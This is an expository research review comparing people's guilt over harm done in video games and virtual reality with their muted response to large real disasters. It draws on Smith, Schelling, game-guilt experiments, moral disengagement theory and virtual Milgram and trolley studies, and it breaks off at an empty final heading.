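# Guilt over simulated harm and indifference to large real harm

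## What is being compared, and the terms needed

People's emotional responses to harm do not reliably match the amount of harm. A person may feel guilty after hurting a character in a video game, where no real person is hurt, and feel very little on learning that a disaster has killed thousands. Psychologists have mostly studied these responses separately, the guilt in research on games and virtual reality and the indifference in research on charitable giving and risk perception. Philosophers have asked which response, if either, is a mistake. Researchers have recently begun to look for the same pattern in AI systems.

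### The two cases

Suppose a video game player shoots an unarmed character who is pleading for her life, and feels bad enough to reload an earlier save and spare her. The next morning, the player reads that an earthquake has killed 4,000 people, thinks this is terrible, and turns to the sports pages.

The first reaction is familiar to many people who play games. For *Video Games Do Guilt Better Than Any Other Art* (Nautilus, 2017), the cognitive scientist Jim Davies asked his friends on social media which games had made them feel guilty. One named The Sims, a game about running a household, because her simulated family had neglected their baby and the baby died. A few friends' recollections show that the feeling occurs, but not how common it is. Players also differ in which simulated harms bother them. *You wouldn't hit a dog, so why would you kill one* (Coghlan and Sparrow, 2020) quotes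 one player who tries to shoot riders off their horses so as not to kill the horses, and another who kills humans in games all the time and sees no reason to care about animals.

The player's two reactions do not by themselves show misplaced priorities, because the cases differ in at least four ways. The harm in the game is simulated, while the harm in the news is real. The game has one victim and the earthquake has thousands. The player pulled the trigger in the game, but at most failed to prevent harm in the earthquake. The player also saw a face and heard a voice in the game, but read a number in the news. This report calls these differences reality, number, agency and presentation. Any one of them, or some combination, could account for the gap in feeling. Davies, for instance, emphasizes agency, arguing that viewers do not feel guilty when they watch Tony Soprano, the gangster in a television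 series, do something evil, but players can feel guilty when they make a game character do the same thing.

### Affect, disutility and the kinds of victim

Affect is felt emotion, as distinct from considered judgement. The newspaper reader may judge the earthquake far worse than anything in the game and still feel less about it. Disutility is the total badness of an outcome for everyone it affects. If a game character has no experiences, shooting her produces no disutility for her, while 4,000 deaths produce roughly 4,000 times the disutility of one. Affect and disutility therefore rank the two cases in opposite orders.

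Simulated harm is harm depicted in a game, a virtual environment or a test, in which no real person is hurt. Whether harm is simulated depends on what actually happens, but a person can respond emotionally only to what he or she believes is happening, and some experiments make use of this difference.

An identified victim is a particular person presented by name, face or story. A statistical victim is just as real but appears only as part of a number or a probability.

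### Why guilt is a separate measure

Guilt is the painful feeling of having done wrong oneself. Pity is sadness about what has happened to someone else, whatever the cause. The newspaper reader did not cause the earthquake and could not have stopped it, so the fitting amount of guilt is none, and it stays at none whether the dead number four or 4,000. (Ignoring an appeal for the survivors might be something to feel guilty about, but then the guilt is about the refusal.)

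A player who reports guilt over the game but not over the news has therefore not yet shown any inconsistency. To find one, an observer would have to compare the same emotion in both cases, either pity for the character with pity for the dead, or guilt over killing one with guilt over killing many.

Experimental work supports distinguishing the two. Miller, Hannikainen and Cushman (2014) built a questionnaire that separates aversion to seeing others in pain, such as watching someone fall down stairs, from aversion to performing a harmless but unpleasant act, such as stabbing a fellow actor with a fake stage knife. In four experiments, aversion to the act was a better predictor than response to suffering of how strongly people condemned harmful behaviour in moral dilemmas. In a fifth, the experimenters varied both factors and found that each made a large independent contribution. The actor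 with the stage knife is in much the same position as the player with the virtual gun, although aversion to doing something is not the same as guilt at having done it.

Guilt also depends on whether people regard the act as theirs. In *How Do Video Games Elicit Guilt in Players?*, Ahn, Grizzard and Lee (2021) say that one step towards guilt is for players to attribute the character's behaviour to themselves. But people can also condemn themselves for what others have done, which psychologists call vicarious guilt. *It is not real until it feels real*, a study in which people watched a crime in virtual reality, raises the possibility that some viewers felt vicarious guilt because they imagined they could have helped. The reported guilt was not intense, and the explanation is still a conjecture.

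People tend to feel emotions other than guilt about real victims they have not harmed. In *From Statistics to Individuals* (2026), participants explored a display in which avatars stood for real victims of femicide. In interviews, they spoke of sadness, shock and anger, and two of them of helplessness; one said she felt like a spectator who could do nothing to help. Guilt was not among the main themes. The participants had just seen an affecting display, but their remarks were about what happened to the victims.

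Compassion differs from pity because it includes a wish to act. *We need to do more ... I need to do more* (2023) distinguishes it from empathy, the sharing or understanding of another's emotions, partly because compassion involves a desire to relieve suffering. Donation studies try to measure that desire. *Evaluating Affective Objectives* (2026), for example, reports a data visualisation experiment that let participants give away part of their payment, because earlier studies in that field had relied on stated intentions or hypothetical scenarios.

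A donation is better evidence of willingness to help than a rating, but it also depends on how much money the donor has and whether the donor thinks it will do any good, so someone can grieve and still give nothing. The choice of measure may even decide the result. *The elusive power of the individual victim* notes that researchers comparing one victim with many have usually measured emotions, donations, or support for a policy, but rarely all three together, and suggests that this may explain why their findings conflict.

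### Smith's earthquake and Schelling's six-year-old

The contrast between feeling and magnitude is much older than video games. In *The Theory of Moral Sentiments*, Smith imagined an earthquake swallowing up all of China and asked how a humane man in Europe would take the news. The man would express his sorrow, reflect on the precariousness of life, perhaps speculate about the effect on European trade, and then return to his business or pleasure as if nothing had happened. If he expected to lose his little finger the next day, he would not sleep, but with a hundred million people dead in China, "provided he never saw them, he will snore with the most profound security". Smith added the chapter containing this passage to the second edition, in 1761, according to AdamSmithWorks' *A Brief History of the Editions of TMS* (2020), though the passage is often dated to 1759, the year of the first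 edition.

In *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* (1759), Adam Smith defines pity or compassion as what we feel for the misery of others when we see it or "are made to conceive it in a very lively manner". This definition offers part of an explanation for indifference to distant catastrophes, which we usually neither see nor imagine vividly.

Smith then asked whether this man would let a hundred million people die to save his finger, and answered that human nature recoils from the idea. He wrote that our "passive feelings" are selfish while our "active principles" are often generous, and he attributed the difference to conscience, which he pictured as an impartial spectator within us who reminds each of us that he is only one of the multitude. On this account, conscience corrects how people act but leaves their feelings as lopsided as before. Smith compared this to correcting for perspective.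 A mountain seen through a window takes up less of the view than the room does, but the viewer still knows that the mountain is larger.

He also put a limit on the correction. He thought that when our conduct makes no difference to other people, we do not always feel a need to restrain our indifference to them, and he was inclined to defend that indifference. Misery over people whom we can "neither serve nor hurt", he argued, only makes us anxious and does them no good. This was a fair description of a European reading about China in 1761, but a modern reader can often send money, so Smith's defense no longer covers indifference to many distant disasters. His example also differs from the game in an important way. It compares the earthquake with a man's concern for his own little finger, which is self-interest, whereas a player who grieves over a fictional stranger is hardly being selfish.

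The economist Thomas Schelling gave the problem its modern form in 1968, in a passage quoted at the start of *Explaining the “Identifiable Victim Effect”* (Jenni and Loewenstein, 1997). He wrote that if a six-year-old girl with brown hair needs thousands of dollars for an operation that will keep her alive until Christmas, small donations will flood the post office. If people instead hear that without a sales tax the hospitals of Massachusetts will decline and slightly more people will die preventable deaths, few will cry or pay. Schelling called the girl's life an individual life and the lives lost in the hospitals statistical lives. Jenni and Loewenstein add the real case of eighteen-month-old Jessica McClure, whose family received more than $700,000 in donations when she was trapped in a well for 58 hours in 1987.

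Schelling's example reflects worse on people than Smith's, because the citizens of Massachusetts can do something about the hospitals. Smith expected conscience to prevail in such cases, yet the money still goes to the girl. According to Econlib, an economics website, Schelling held, however, that a community may reasonably pay more to rescue a known victim than to prevent an equivalent statistical death, because abandoning someone in distress is different from accepting a small risk.

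The contrast between identified and statistical lives also combines several differences that need to be separated. Jenni and Loewenstein list four. We know vivid details about identified victims. Their deaths are usually certain unless someone acts, whereas statistical deaths are a matter of probability. Identified victims make up a large share of the group at risk, often all of it, as the girl in the well did. People also decide about identified victims after the accident has happened, but about statistical victims beforehand.

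### The grid of comparisons

The cases of the player and the newspaper reader differ in all four factors (reality, number, agency and presentation), so comparing them cannot show which difference explains the player's guilt and the reader's indifference. Isolating one factor requires two cases that differ only in that factor. To test number, the player could shoot one character or a crowd in the same game. To test agency, she could shoot the character herself or stand by while another player did it. To test presentation, the game could show the death or report it as a line in a score table. To test reality, she could perform the same action on the same screen while believing that it harmed a real person.

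Each factor has eight such pairs, and the answer may differ among them. For example, the number of deaths might matter a lot when people have done the killing themselves and hardly at all when they read about it.

Researchers have studied a fair number of these combinations, though often with different measures. *Moral dilemmas in virtual reality* (Pucci and Gagliardi, 2025), a review of 29 papers, describes an experiment on agency within a simulation. In it, 293 people faced the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will kill either five people or one. Some participants had to pull a lever to save the five, while others had to leave it alone to save them. About nine in ten saved the five in both groups, but those who had to act were more physiologically aroused. Most of the studies in the review recorded choices or arousal, and few included questions about anything like guilt.

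*Autonomous Vehicles Require Socio-Political Acceptance* reports a virtual driving task in which participants had to hit either one person or a group of two, four or six. They hit the single person in 95.4% of trials, and the size of the group did not seem to matter. Because participants only chose between one person and several, the task can show that they thought more deaths were worse, but not how much worse six deaths felt to them than two.

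*Surviving at Any Cost* (Cristofari and Guitton, 2014) analysed the guilt that players of a multiplayer zombie game reported without being asked. The guilt varied with the nature of the consequences and predicted later attempts to make amends.

In *A Sorrow Shared Is a Sorrow Halved*, Konis, Haran and colleagues (2016) had 127 participants read about a dentist who postpones treating one, three or ten patients in pain so that he can go fishing. On a scale from 0 to 10, readers rated the dentist about equally guilty in each case (7.00, 7.25 and 7.20), but their support for suing or suspending him was lower when there was more than one patient (5.72, 3.23 and 4.15). "Guilt" here means how guilty readers judged the dentist to be, not how guilty they felt themselves. The dentist is also invented, so the story doesn't fit clearly into either simulated or real harm.

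*The elusive power of the individual victim* points out that in many older studies, the appeal for many victims also used more statistics, so the number of victims and the way they were presented varied together. *Mental Imagery, Impact, and Affect* avoids this problem by varying the two independently. Its first study showed 168 people a hypothetical appeal for one or five starving children, either with pictures and names or with only a number.

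The reality factor is the hardest to study, because experimenters are not allowed to do serious harm. Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets (2018), in *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys*, used deception instead. According to BPS's *Psychology’s favourite moral thought experiment doesn’t predict real-world behaviour*, participants believed that a machine was about to give five mice a painful shock and that a button would divert it to a single mouse. Others only heard the situation described. No mouse received a shock. *Beyond Hypotheticals* used real but minor harm, asking 438 people whether to let two people receive a painful shock or to shock a third. Neither design varied the number of victims. Blatter (2017) asked participants to kill bugs, in some studies a fixed number of them, and measured their guilt afterwards to test whether affirming one's own values beforehand softens the distress.

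| Study | Harm | Victims | Participant's part | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Autonomous Vehicles Require Socio-Political Acceptance* | Simulated | 1 against 2, 4 or 6 | Own act | Choice |
| Cristofari and Guitton | Simulated | Not set by the researchers | Own act | Own guilt |
| Konis and colleagues | Described, invented | 1, 3 or 10 | Reader | Guilt attributed to the wrongdoer, sanctions |
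| *Mental Imagery, Impact, and Affect* | Described, hypothetical appeal | 1 or 5 | Possible donor | Hypothetical donation |
| Bostyn and colleagues | Believed real, or hypothetical | 1 against 5 mice | Own act or inaction | Choice |
| *Beyond Hypotheticals* | Real, minor | 1 against 2 | Own act or inaction | Choice, motives |
| Blatter | Bug-killing | Chosen or fixed | Own act | Own guilt |

None of these studies measures people's own guilt while giving some people one victim and others many. A short search of PubMed, preprint servers and the general web in October 2026 also found no study that varies both whether the harm is simulated or real and whether there is one victim or many. Such a study would need four groups to perform the same act and answer the same question about guilt. Each group would have a different combination of one or several victims, believed to be simulated or real.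 The mouse experiment suggests that this could be done without hurting anyone.

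## Measuring guilt over harm done in video games

To study guilt over simulated harm, researchers have people harm a video game character and then ask how guilty they feel. In most of these experiments, players report more guilt after unjustified violence than after justified violence. The guilt tends to be mild, though, and fades with repeated play.

### How a guilt experiment works

To study guilt over violence in video games, researchers usually give everyone nearly the same game and vary the reason for the violence. If they only asked people how guilty they felt after playing a shooting game, the answers might reflect frustration with the controls or discomfort at being in a laboratory, as well as guilt about the killing.

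Hartmann, in *The “Moral Disengagement in Violent Videogames” Model*, describes an experiment that used a modified version of Operation Flashpoint, a military shooting game. All participants saw an opening scene in which United Nations soldiers approach a torture camp. The researchers then randomly assigned each participant to play either a UN soldier attacking the camp or a paramilitary soldier defending it. The defenders felt guiltier. Random assignment makes it unlikely that this was because they were already more prone to guilt.

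Participants usually play for about ten to fifteen minutes and then fill in a questionnaire. Several research groups have used the same three items, on which players rate how far they feel "regret", "sorry about something you've done" and "like you've done something wrong". The researchers average the answers and often express the difference between groups of players as Cohen's d, the difference between the two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individuals vary. If d is 0.5, a randomly chosen member of the guiltier group will outscore a randomly chosen member of the other group about 64% of the time.

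Some researchers also measure trait empathy (how readily a person empathises in general) to test whether it moderates the role's effect, making it stronger in some people than in others. Hartmann, Toz and Brandon (2010) re-analysed the torture-camp experiment and found that unjustified violence produced more guilt particularly in more empathetic players. In another experiment, they told some participants the names, jobs, family status and preferences of the characters they had to shoot, and told others nothing. Although the harm was simulated for everyone, participants felt guiltier about shooting the characters they knew about, especially if they were more empathetic.

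These experiments were small, with 49 and 80 participants. An experiment that splits 49 people into two groups has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if d is at least about 0.8, and showing that the difference depends on empathy requires even more people. A larger survey gives the empathy finding some support. Hartmann, Möller and Krause (2015), in *Factors underlying male and female use of violent video games*, showed 444 people a trailer for a military shooter and asked how guilty they would expect to feel while playing it. Expected guilt had a modest correlation of 0.32 with trait empathy.

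### How strong the guilt is

A difference between two groups can be reliable even if neither group feels very guilty. To judge how strong the guilt is, we need something to compare it with. In *Being Bad in a Video Game Can Make Us Morally Sensitive* (2014), Grizzard, Tamborini and colleagues randomly assigned 185 students either to play a shooting game for about ten minutes, as a terrorist or a UN soldier, or to write a short paragraph about a memory. The writers described either a time when they had felt particularly guilty or an ordinary day. Everyone then answered the same three guilt questions.

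People who played terrorists averaged 4.55 on guilt, and those who played UN soldiers averaged 3.24 (d = 0.51). People who recalled feeling guilty averaged 5.79, against 3.75 for those who recalled an ordinary day (d = 1.13). The terrorist players' average was about two fifths of the way from the ordinary-day average to the guilty-memory average. The UN players also spent their ten minutes shooting people, but they reported no more guilt than people who recalled an ordinary day. Simulated killing seems to have added little guilt when it had a good justification.

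The comparison with real guilt is rough. Participants who wrote about real guilt chose an incident they felt particularly guilty about, which may have been far worse than anything most people do in a typical year, but they were remembering it rather than having just done it. Grizzard and colleagues concluded that guilt from games is "functionally similar" to real guilt. Both experiences raised scores on the same three questions, but that is too little evidence to support this conclusion.

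The estimate for the game is also imprecise. The researchers excluded the 30 of 98 players who could not correctly say which side they had been on. With the remaining 68, a rough 95% confidence interval for d runs from almost zero to about 1. The role probably had a smaller effect on players as a whole than 0.51 suggests, because the excluded players may not have noticed or remembered whether they were terrorists.

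*Testing Moral Disengagement and Proteus Effect Predictions on Feelings of Guilt* (Huang-Isherwood and Peña, 2021) reports an effect of almost the same size in a larger experiment. In a game built for the study and set in a luxury department store, 179 students played either gang members shooting at police officers or police officers shooting at gang members. Most of the students remembered their role, and the analysis included those who did not. On a scale from 1 (rarely or never) to 5 (very often), the gang members averaged 2.51 for guilt and the police officers 1.90 (d = 0.53). One of the paper's tables swaps these averages, but the text and the statistical test both indicate that the gang members felt guiltier.

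Even the gang members scored below the midpoint of the guilt scale. Players reported how often they had felt guilty during the game, so the scores do not directly measure how intense their guilt was.

Survey respondents who watched the trailer gave even lower scores, expecting to feel guilt of 1.69 on average on a scale from 1 to 5 (1.43 for men and 2.27 for women). They were predicting how they would feel playing a soldier in an American special unit, not reporting guilt after an atrocity. Another 116 respondents chose not to watch the trailer, and they were more empathetic on average, so the survey probably understates how guilty people in general would feel. It may be a better guide to people who would choose to play.

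### Hartmann's model

Players often explain their lack of guilt by saying that nothing really happened. Hartmann thinks this explanation is incomplete, because many players are uneasy about shooting innocent children in a game, and those children are no more real than the soldiers. His model has four steps:

1. Players automatically perceive characters as social beings with minds of their own. Eye movements, natural voices and lifelike motion help to create this impression. Players know that the character is not alive, but it feels alive, and the knowledge often recedes into the background during play.
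2. People learn to treat social beings as deserving moral consideration, so players tend to extend this consideration to characters.
3. Harming a character without good reason therefore violates the player's own norms and causes guilt, which makes the game less enjoyable.
4. Most violent games are made to be enjoyed, so they contain moral disengagement cues, features that make the violence feel acceptable. These cues keep players from feeling guilty.

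Hartmann borrows the cues from the psychologist Albert Bandura, who used the idea of moral disengagement to explain how people commit real violence, for instance in war, without condemning themselves. Bandura distinguished eight ways people morally disengage.

| Form of disengagement | How it makes violence feel acceptable |
|---|---|
| Moral justification | The violence serves a higher purpose, such as saving the world |
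| Euphemistic labelling | Dead civilians become "collateral damage" |
| Advantageous comparison | The victims have done something even worse |
| Attribution of blame | The victims brought it on themselves |
| Displacement of responsibility | Someone in authority gave the order |
| Diffusion of responsibility | Many others took part |
| Disregard or distortion of consequences | The victims are far away, or their suffering stays out of sight |
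| Dehumanisation | The victims are vermin, monsters or interchangeable targets |

These features are common in games. Hartmann cites an analysis of 189 military shooters in which 64% were set in the Second World War, a conflict with clear moral sides, and the games usually did not show suffering or civilian casualties. But the fact that these features are common does not show that they reduce guilt. Designers might include them for other reasons, such as that monsters may be fun to fight.

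The experimental evidence for individual cues is mixed. In two experiments reported in *It's Okay to Shoot a Character* (Hartmann and Vorderer, 2010), players felt less guilty when they fought for a just purpose and when they perceived less mayhem. Distorting the consequences of violence had no effect, and neither did making opponents look nonhuman or giving players reason to blame them. Hartmann's later article cites this work as evidence that blameworthy opponents and the portrayal of consequences do affect guilt, which is hard to reconcile with the original paper's summary. He also cites an experiment by Lin (2011) in which people felt less guilt after fighting monsters than after fighting humans. Moral justification has the most consistent support, since the experiments with terrorists and gang members also support it.

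Hartmann and Vorderer also found that players felt less guilty when they framed the situation as "just a game" or "just an experiment". This creates some difficulty for the model, because if thinking of the harm as simulated reduces guilt, then knowing that it is simulated must matter to some extent, as players claim. Hartmann can accommodate this because he thinks such knowledge weakens the automatic response without eliminating it. He cites a study in which people showed a substantial stress response to an angry virtual character but a much larger one to an angry human. It is still disputed how much of the usual absence of guilt comes from knowing that the victims are unreal and how much comes from the excuses the game provides.

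Kjeldgaard-Christiansen, in *A Conceptual Critique of the Use of Moral Disengagement Theory*, objects to the model's central concept, moral disengagement, which means misrepresenting one's own immoral act to justify it. A game about rescuing prisoners from torturers does not obviously misrepresent anything, because the violence is justified within the story. Likewise, someone who shoots zombies may never have felt any moral concern for them, and so had none to disengage.

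A simpler account of the results is that players judge fictional violence by the facts of the fiction, much as they would judge real violence by the real facts. Both accounts predict that players will feel guiltier when playing terrorists than when playing UN soldiers, so comparing the two roles cannot show which account is correct.

The claim that guilt spoils enjoyment is also uncertain. In the survey, people who expected more guilt expected less enjoyment (a correlation of −0.55). But Hartmann and Vorderer found that the cues had mixed effects on enjoyment. In Shafer's study of 83 players, *Moral Choice in Video Games*, those who made an evil choice enjoyed the game as much as those who made a good one.

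### Whether players regard the act as theirs

Players can also avoid guilt by blaming the character or the rules of the game for what happens. Ahn and colleagues tested this with 101 students, who played the same seven-minute chapter of Heavy Rain, a game about catching a serial killer. In the chapter, Scott Shelby questions the mother of a murder victim, and she begins to cry. Before playing, some students read that Shelby was a detective hired to stop the killer, and others read that he was the killer.

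The more students saw Shelby's actions as their own, the guiltier they felt. Those who thought worse of Shelby also felt guiltier, but they were less inclined to see his actions as their own, which would tend to reduce their guilt. These opposing tendencies may help explain why the backstory's indirect effect on guilt was not statistically significant (p = 0.092), even though the backstory had a very large effect on what students thought of Shelby (d = 2.29).

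The laboratory scores from the shooting experiments could underestimate guilt over freely chosen acts. A student told to play a terrorist can easily think of the violence as the researcher's idea. Someone at home who chooses to kill a harmless character has less of an excuse and might feel guiltier.

### What else the scores might measure

Participants may also report guilt because they think the researcher expects it, which psychologists call a demand effect. Random assignment does not solve this problem, because what participants think is expected depends on the role they played. A student who has just played a terrorist can probably guess the expected answer when asked whether she feels she has done something wrong.

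Huang-Isherwood and Peña did not mention the topic when recruiting, told participants that they were testing materials for future research, and excluded those who were highly suspicious. These precautions should have made it harder to guess that the study compared two roles, but participants would still have known that shooting police officers is generally considered wrong.

The scales may also pick up dislike of the game. A player could feel "regret" about having signed up, or that she has "done something wrong" because she wasted her ammunition. Comparing people who play the same game should cancel out a general dislike of shooting games, but not a dislike of playing the villain. In Hartmann and Vorderer's experiments, the factors that reduced guilt also reduced general negative feelings, so it is hard to tell how much of the change was specific to guilt.

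In *Game Violence and Moral Distress*, Wagener and Melzer (2024) measured moral distress, a broader reaction than guilt. In their online experiment, 313 people watched a violent game clip, read a violent text or watched a non-violent video. The clip and the text both caused more moral distress than the non-violent video. These participants had not harmed anyone, even in a game, so their distress could not be guilt in the strict sense. In a laboratory experiment with 69 people, playing a violent version of a game also caused more distress than playing a non-violent one.

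In that second experiment, the effect was stronger in people with low scores for Machiavellianism, everyday sadism, psychopathy and narcissism. The larger online experiment found no such pattern. Personality may matter only when people commit the violence themselves, but a sample of 69 is small for establishing this.

The choice of participants probably raises the guilt scores. In Huang-Isherwood and Peña's experiment, 85% of participants were women, and most had little experience with shooting games. In the trailer survey, women expected to feel more guilt than men did, and Wagener and Melzer found that experienced players felt less distress after playing. Habitual players of violent games may therefore feel considerably less guilt than these students did.

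### Fading guilt and real suffering

Experienced players might feel less guilt because playing has changed them, or because people who feel guilty give up violent games. To find out, Grizzard and three colleagues had the same people play repeatedly in an experiment published in print in 2017. According to Huang-Isherwood and Peña, participants played the modified Operation Flashpoint for four days in either a justified or an unjustified role, and on the fifth day everyone played as a terrorist in a different game, Call of Duty.

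The unjustified role caused more guilt over the first four days, but guilt declined with repeated play. People who had practised the unjustified role also felt less guilty when they played the new game. According to the University at Buffalo's announcement (2016), this may be because players became less sensitive to anything that would normally cause guilt, or because they learned to ignore details that do not help them win, including signs of suffering.

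The second explanation does not easily explain the result on the fifth day, because both groups had spent four days learning what to ignore in a shooting game, yet their guilt differed. Perhaps players in the unjustified role had more reason to remind themselves that the victims were artificial. In either case, the practical question is whether the change is limited to games.

Lengersdorff and colleagues tested reactions to real suffering in *Neuroimaging and behavioral evidence that violent video games exert no negative effect*. They had 89 young men with little or no experience of violent games play the crime game Grand Theft Auto V for seven hours over two weeks. The 45 men in the violent group earned money for killing characters and killed an average of 2,845 each. The other 44 played a version without violence and photographed characters instead.

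Before and after the two weeks, each man lay in a brain scanner while someone working with the researchers received painful or harmless electric shocks. The men rated how painful the shocks were for that person and how unpleasant they were to watch. If violent play had blunted empathy, the gap between ratings of painful and harmless shocks should have shrunk more in the violent-game group.

Violent play hardly reduced empathy. Compared with the control group, the violent group's response fell by about 1.6 points out of 100 for the other person's pain and 0.9 points for their own unpleasant feelings. The data were more likely if violent play had no effect than if it reduced empathy, by a factor of 3.1 for the first measure and 7.7 for the second. The violent group did not find violent pictures less unpleasant either.

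These ratings are more informative than the brain scans because they were much more stable between sessions. A participant's brain response in the first session barely predicted his response in the second, and Lengersdorff and colleagues acknowledge that the scans would not be convincing evidence on their own. Even with the ratings, the study could have missed a small effect. According to the researchers' simulations, if violent play had reduced empathy by d = 0.3, the study would have had an 85% chance of detecting it in the ratings of unpleasantness, but only a 46% chance in the ratings of the other person's pain.

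Other studies have found more desensitisation. An influential review by Anderson and colleagues (2010) estimated an effect on empathy and desensitisation of about d = 0.4. Many studies in this field either compared habitual players with other people, which cannot show that the games caused the difference, or tested people immediately after playing, when the effect might be temporary. Lengersdorff and colleagues avoided both problems, but they studied only adult men who did not normally play violent games and who played for just seven hours.

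Fading guilt and stable empathy are compatible. Players in the repeated-play experiment became less troubled by their own acts against characters, while the men in the scanner study continued to respond to a real person's pain. The scanner study is evidence against the idea that a few hours of play makes people generally numb. It did not measure guilt, so it leaves open whether repeated play changes how people feel about real harm they have done.

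In a 2014 experiment, Grizzard and colleagues found that players who felt guiltier after the game gave more weight to care and fairness in their moral judgements, with correlations of 0.28 and 0.35. They inferred that guilt had made the players more morally sensitive. But they had randomly assigned the players' roles, not their guilt, and role had almost no relationship with concern for care (0.07) or fairness (0.13). Players who already cared more about these things may have felt guiltier.

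The scanner study also showed the men pictures of both real and game violence. The researchers estimated that violent content made real pictures about 85 points more unpleasant than neutral ones on a 100-point scale, and game pictures about 63 points more unpleasant. The men found simulated violence very unpleasant to look at, though less so than real violence.

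## Whether people act on their moral judgements in virtual reality and with real stakes

Researchers can ask people to judge a harm described in writing, watch what they do in a simulation, or give them a choice that appears to hurt someone real. In most experiments that compare these methods, people are more willing to cause harm when they have to act than when they only read about the case. Written answers are therefore reasonable evidence of what people think is right, but weak evidence of what they would do. Simulations are more useful for studying how people react, because people become stressed and hesitate even when they know the victim is not real.

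### Giving shocks to a virtual person

In Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments of the 1960s, an experimenter told participants to give increasingly strong electric shocks to a "learner" who made mistakes in a memory test. Participants did not know that the shocks were fake and that the learner was working with the experimenter. In one version, 65% of 40 participants continued to the maximum of 450 volts. Most of them were visibly distressed, and ethical objections later prevented researchers from repeating the experiments in full.

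*A Virtual Reprise of the Stanley Milgram Obedience Experiments* (Slater, Antley and colleagues, 2006) used a computer-generated woman as the learner, and all the participants knew she was not real. Twenty-three of them saw and heard her throughout. She showed increasing discomfort, protested that she had never agreed to this, and finally slumped forward and fell silent. Another 11 participants saw her only for a few seconds at the start, then received her answers as text, without any protests.

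All 11 participants from whom the learner was hidden gave the full 20 shocks. Six of the 23 who could see her stopped early, three of them one shock before the end. With groups this small, chance alone would produce a difference this large about one time in seven. The groups differed more clearly in whether they had wanted to stop, with 12 of the 23 saying they had, compared with one of the 11.

Participants also hesitated when the learner stopped answering near the end, although the rules required them to treat silence as a mistake and give a shock. Those who could see her typically waited 23 seconds before declaring the answer incorrect, while those who could not waited seven. Eight of those who could see her read the question out again, which nobody in the other group did. Their group's average heart rate rose from 70 beats per minute at rest to 78 at the end of the test, while the other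 group's was about 78 at rest and 79 at the end.

Several participants said they had to keep reassuring themselves that nothing was really happening. This fits Hartmann's view that knowing a character is unreal weakens the automatic response to it without removing it. But the hidden learner never complained, so the experiment can't show whether the difference between the groups was due to the learner's face, her voice or her protests.

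In *Participant concerns for the Learner in a Virtual Reality replication* (2018), Gonzalez-Franco, Slater and colleagues looked for signs of concern in people who kept giving shocks. Of their 40 participants, all male students, 34 gave every shock. Participants read out four possible answers to each question and tended to say the correct one more loudly, as if to help the learner. They also hesitated longer before the last two shocks than before earlier ones.

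The correct answer was printed in capital letters, which might have made people stress it anyway. To check, the researchers had 20 other students read the same words with no learner present. These students also stressed the correct word, but less. The comparison is not ideal, because the researchers recruited these students afterwards instead of assigning people to groups at random, and they were about five years older on average. Still, the experiment suggests that obedience rates are a poor measure of how much people care.

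### Pretending to hurt a real person

People also react to pretend violence outside virtual reality. In *Simulating Murder*, Cushman, Gray and colleagues (2012) had one group of participants carry out five mock attacks. They fired a replica handgun into a research assistant's face, drew a rubber knife across his throat, hit a rubber hand with a rock, hammered on his protected shin and smacked a realistic baby doll against a table. A second group watched someone else do these things. A third group made similar movements that did not look harmful, such as cutting a cardboard loaf of bread. The experimenter stressed to everyone that the actions were pretend.

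The researchers measured how far participants' blood vessels narrowed, which is a sign of stress. In the minute before the first action, this measure rose by about 90 units in people about to perform an attack, compared with about 31 in those about to watch one and 30 in those about to do something harmless.

Cushman and colleagues concluded that people are averse to the act itself, perhaps because they have learned to associate such acts with suffering. If people were upset only because they imagined the victim's pain, watching should have been about as stressful as acting. The finding supports the distinction between aversion to acting and aversion to suffering that Miller, Hannikainen and Cushman later made in their questionnaire.

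Narrowed blood vessels do not show guilt in particular, and participants could have been nervous about doing something so strange to someone they had just met. The researchers also excluded 33 of the 108 participants from this analysis, mostly because of faulty equipment, mistakes or implausible readings. When participants rated their own negative feelings afterwards, those who had acted reported feeling no worse than those who had watched, so the difference appeared only in the bodily measure.

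Participants whose blood vessels narrowed more were less willing to endorse harming one person to save several in written dilemmas (a correlation of −0.32). If people find performing a harmful act especially aversive, they should be more reluctant to sacrifice someone in virtual reality than on paper. Virtual versions of the trolley problem have not confirmed this.

### The trolley problem in virtual reality

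In the switch version of the trolley problem, a switch diverts the trolley from five people to one. In the footbridge version, the only way to save the five is to push someone off a bridge into the trolley's path. Pan and Slater's *Moral Dilemma in Virtual Reality* cites an earlier survey in which 85% of people would use the switch but only 12% would push.

In *Virtual morality* (2012), Navarrete, McDonald and colleagues built the switch version of the trolley problem in immersive virtual reality. According to Nicholson's *Killing 1 Person to Save 5*, 147 people stood in front of a railway switch and watched five people walk along a track next to a ravine. *Using Virtual Reality to Assess Ethical Decisions in Road Traffic Scenarios* reports that about 90% sacrificed one person to save the five, much the same as in text-based studies. People who were more physiologically aroused were less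 likely to make the sacrifice.

In 2014, Patil and colleagues compared written dilemmas with three-dimensional versions on an ordinary computer screen. They found that people were more aroused in the simulation and more willing to sacrifice one person to save a larger number. Later accounts differ on how large the difference was. *Using Virtual Reality to Assess Ethical Decisions in Road Traffic Scenarios* says only that more people endorsed the sacrifice in the simulation, while *Virtual Reality for Enhanced Ecological Validity and Experimental Control* says people made the sacrifice in the simulation but not on paper. A report in Time, apparently about the same experiment, says people acted to save the larger number 95% of the time on average.

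The footbridge version produced a much larger gap. In *Virtual Morality*, Francis, Howard and colleagues (2016) gave 20 students a virtual reality headset and a joystick. Each student stood on a bridge behind a large man while a trolley approached five people on the track. A voice told the student that pushing the man would save the five, and that the choice was theirs. Seventy percent pushed him. In a separate group of 20 who read the dilemma, 20% called pushing morally acceptable and 10% said they would do it. The researchers repeated the experiment with 60 members of the public. Of those in virtual reality, 63% pushed, while 10% of the readers called pushing acceptable and 10% said they would do it.

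Heart rates rose by about five beats per minute during the virtual dilemma in both experiments. People whose heart rates rose more were no more or less likely to push, so the researchers did not reproduce Navarrete's link between arousal and refusal. But they measured heart rate only before the dilemma and after the deaths, so the measurements don't separate the stress of deciding from the shock of seeing what happened.

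Some of the gap may come from the procedure. Before the dilemma, participants in virtual reality had practised pushing an object with the joystick. The voice then suggested pushing the man and told them to do it now if they were going to do it. They may have assumed that the experiment was about pushing, or wanted to see what would happen. Francis and colleagues had another 40 people answer written dilemmas with either a joystick or a keyboard, and the device made no difference. However, this check could not detect an effect of the practice task or the voice.

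### Money against another person's pain

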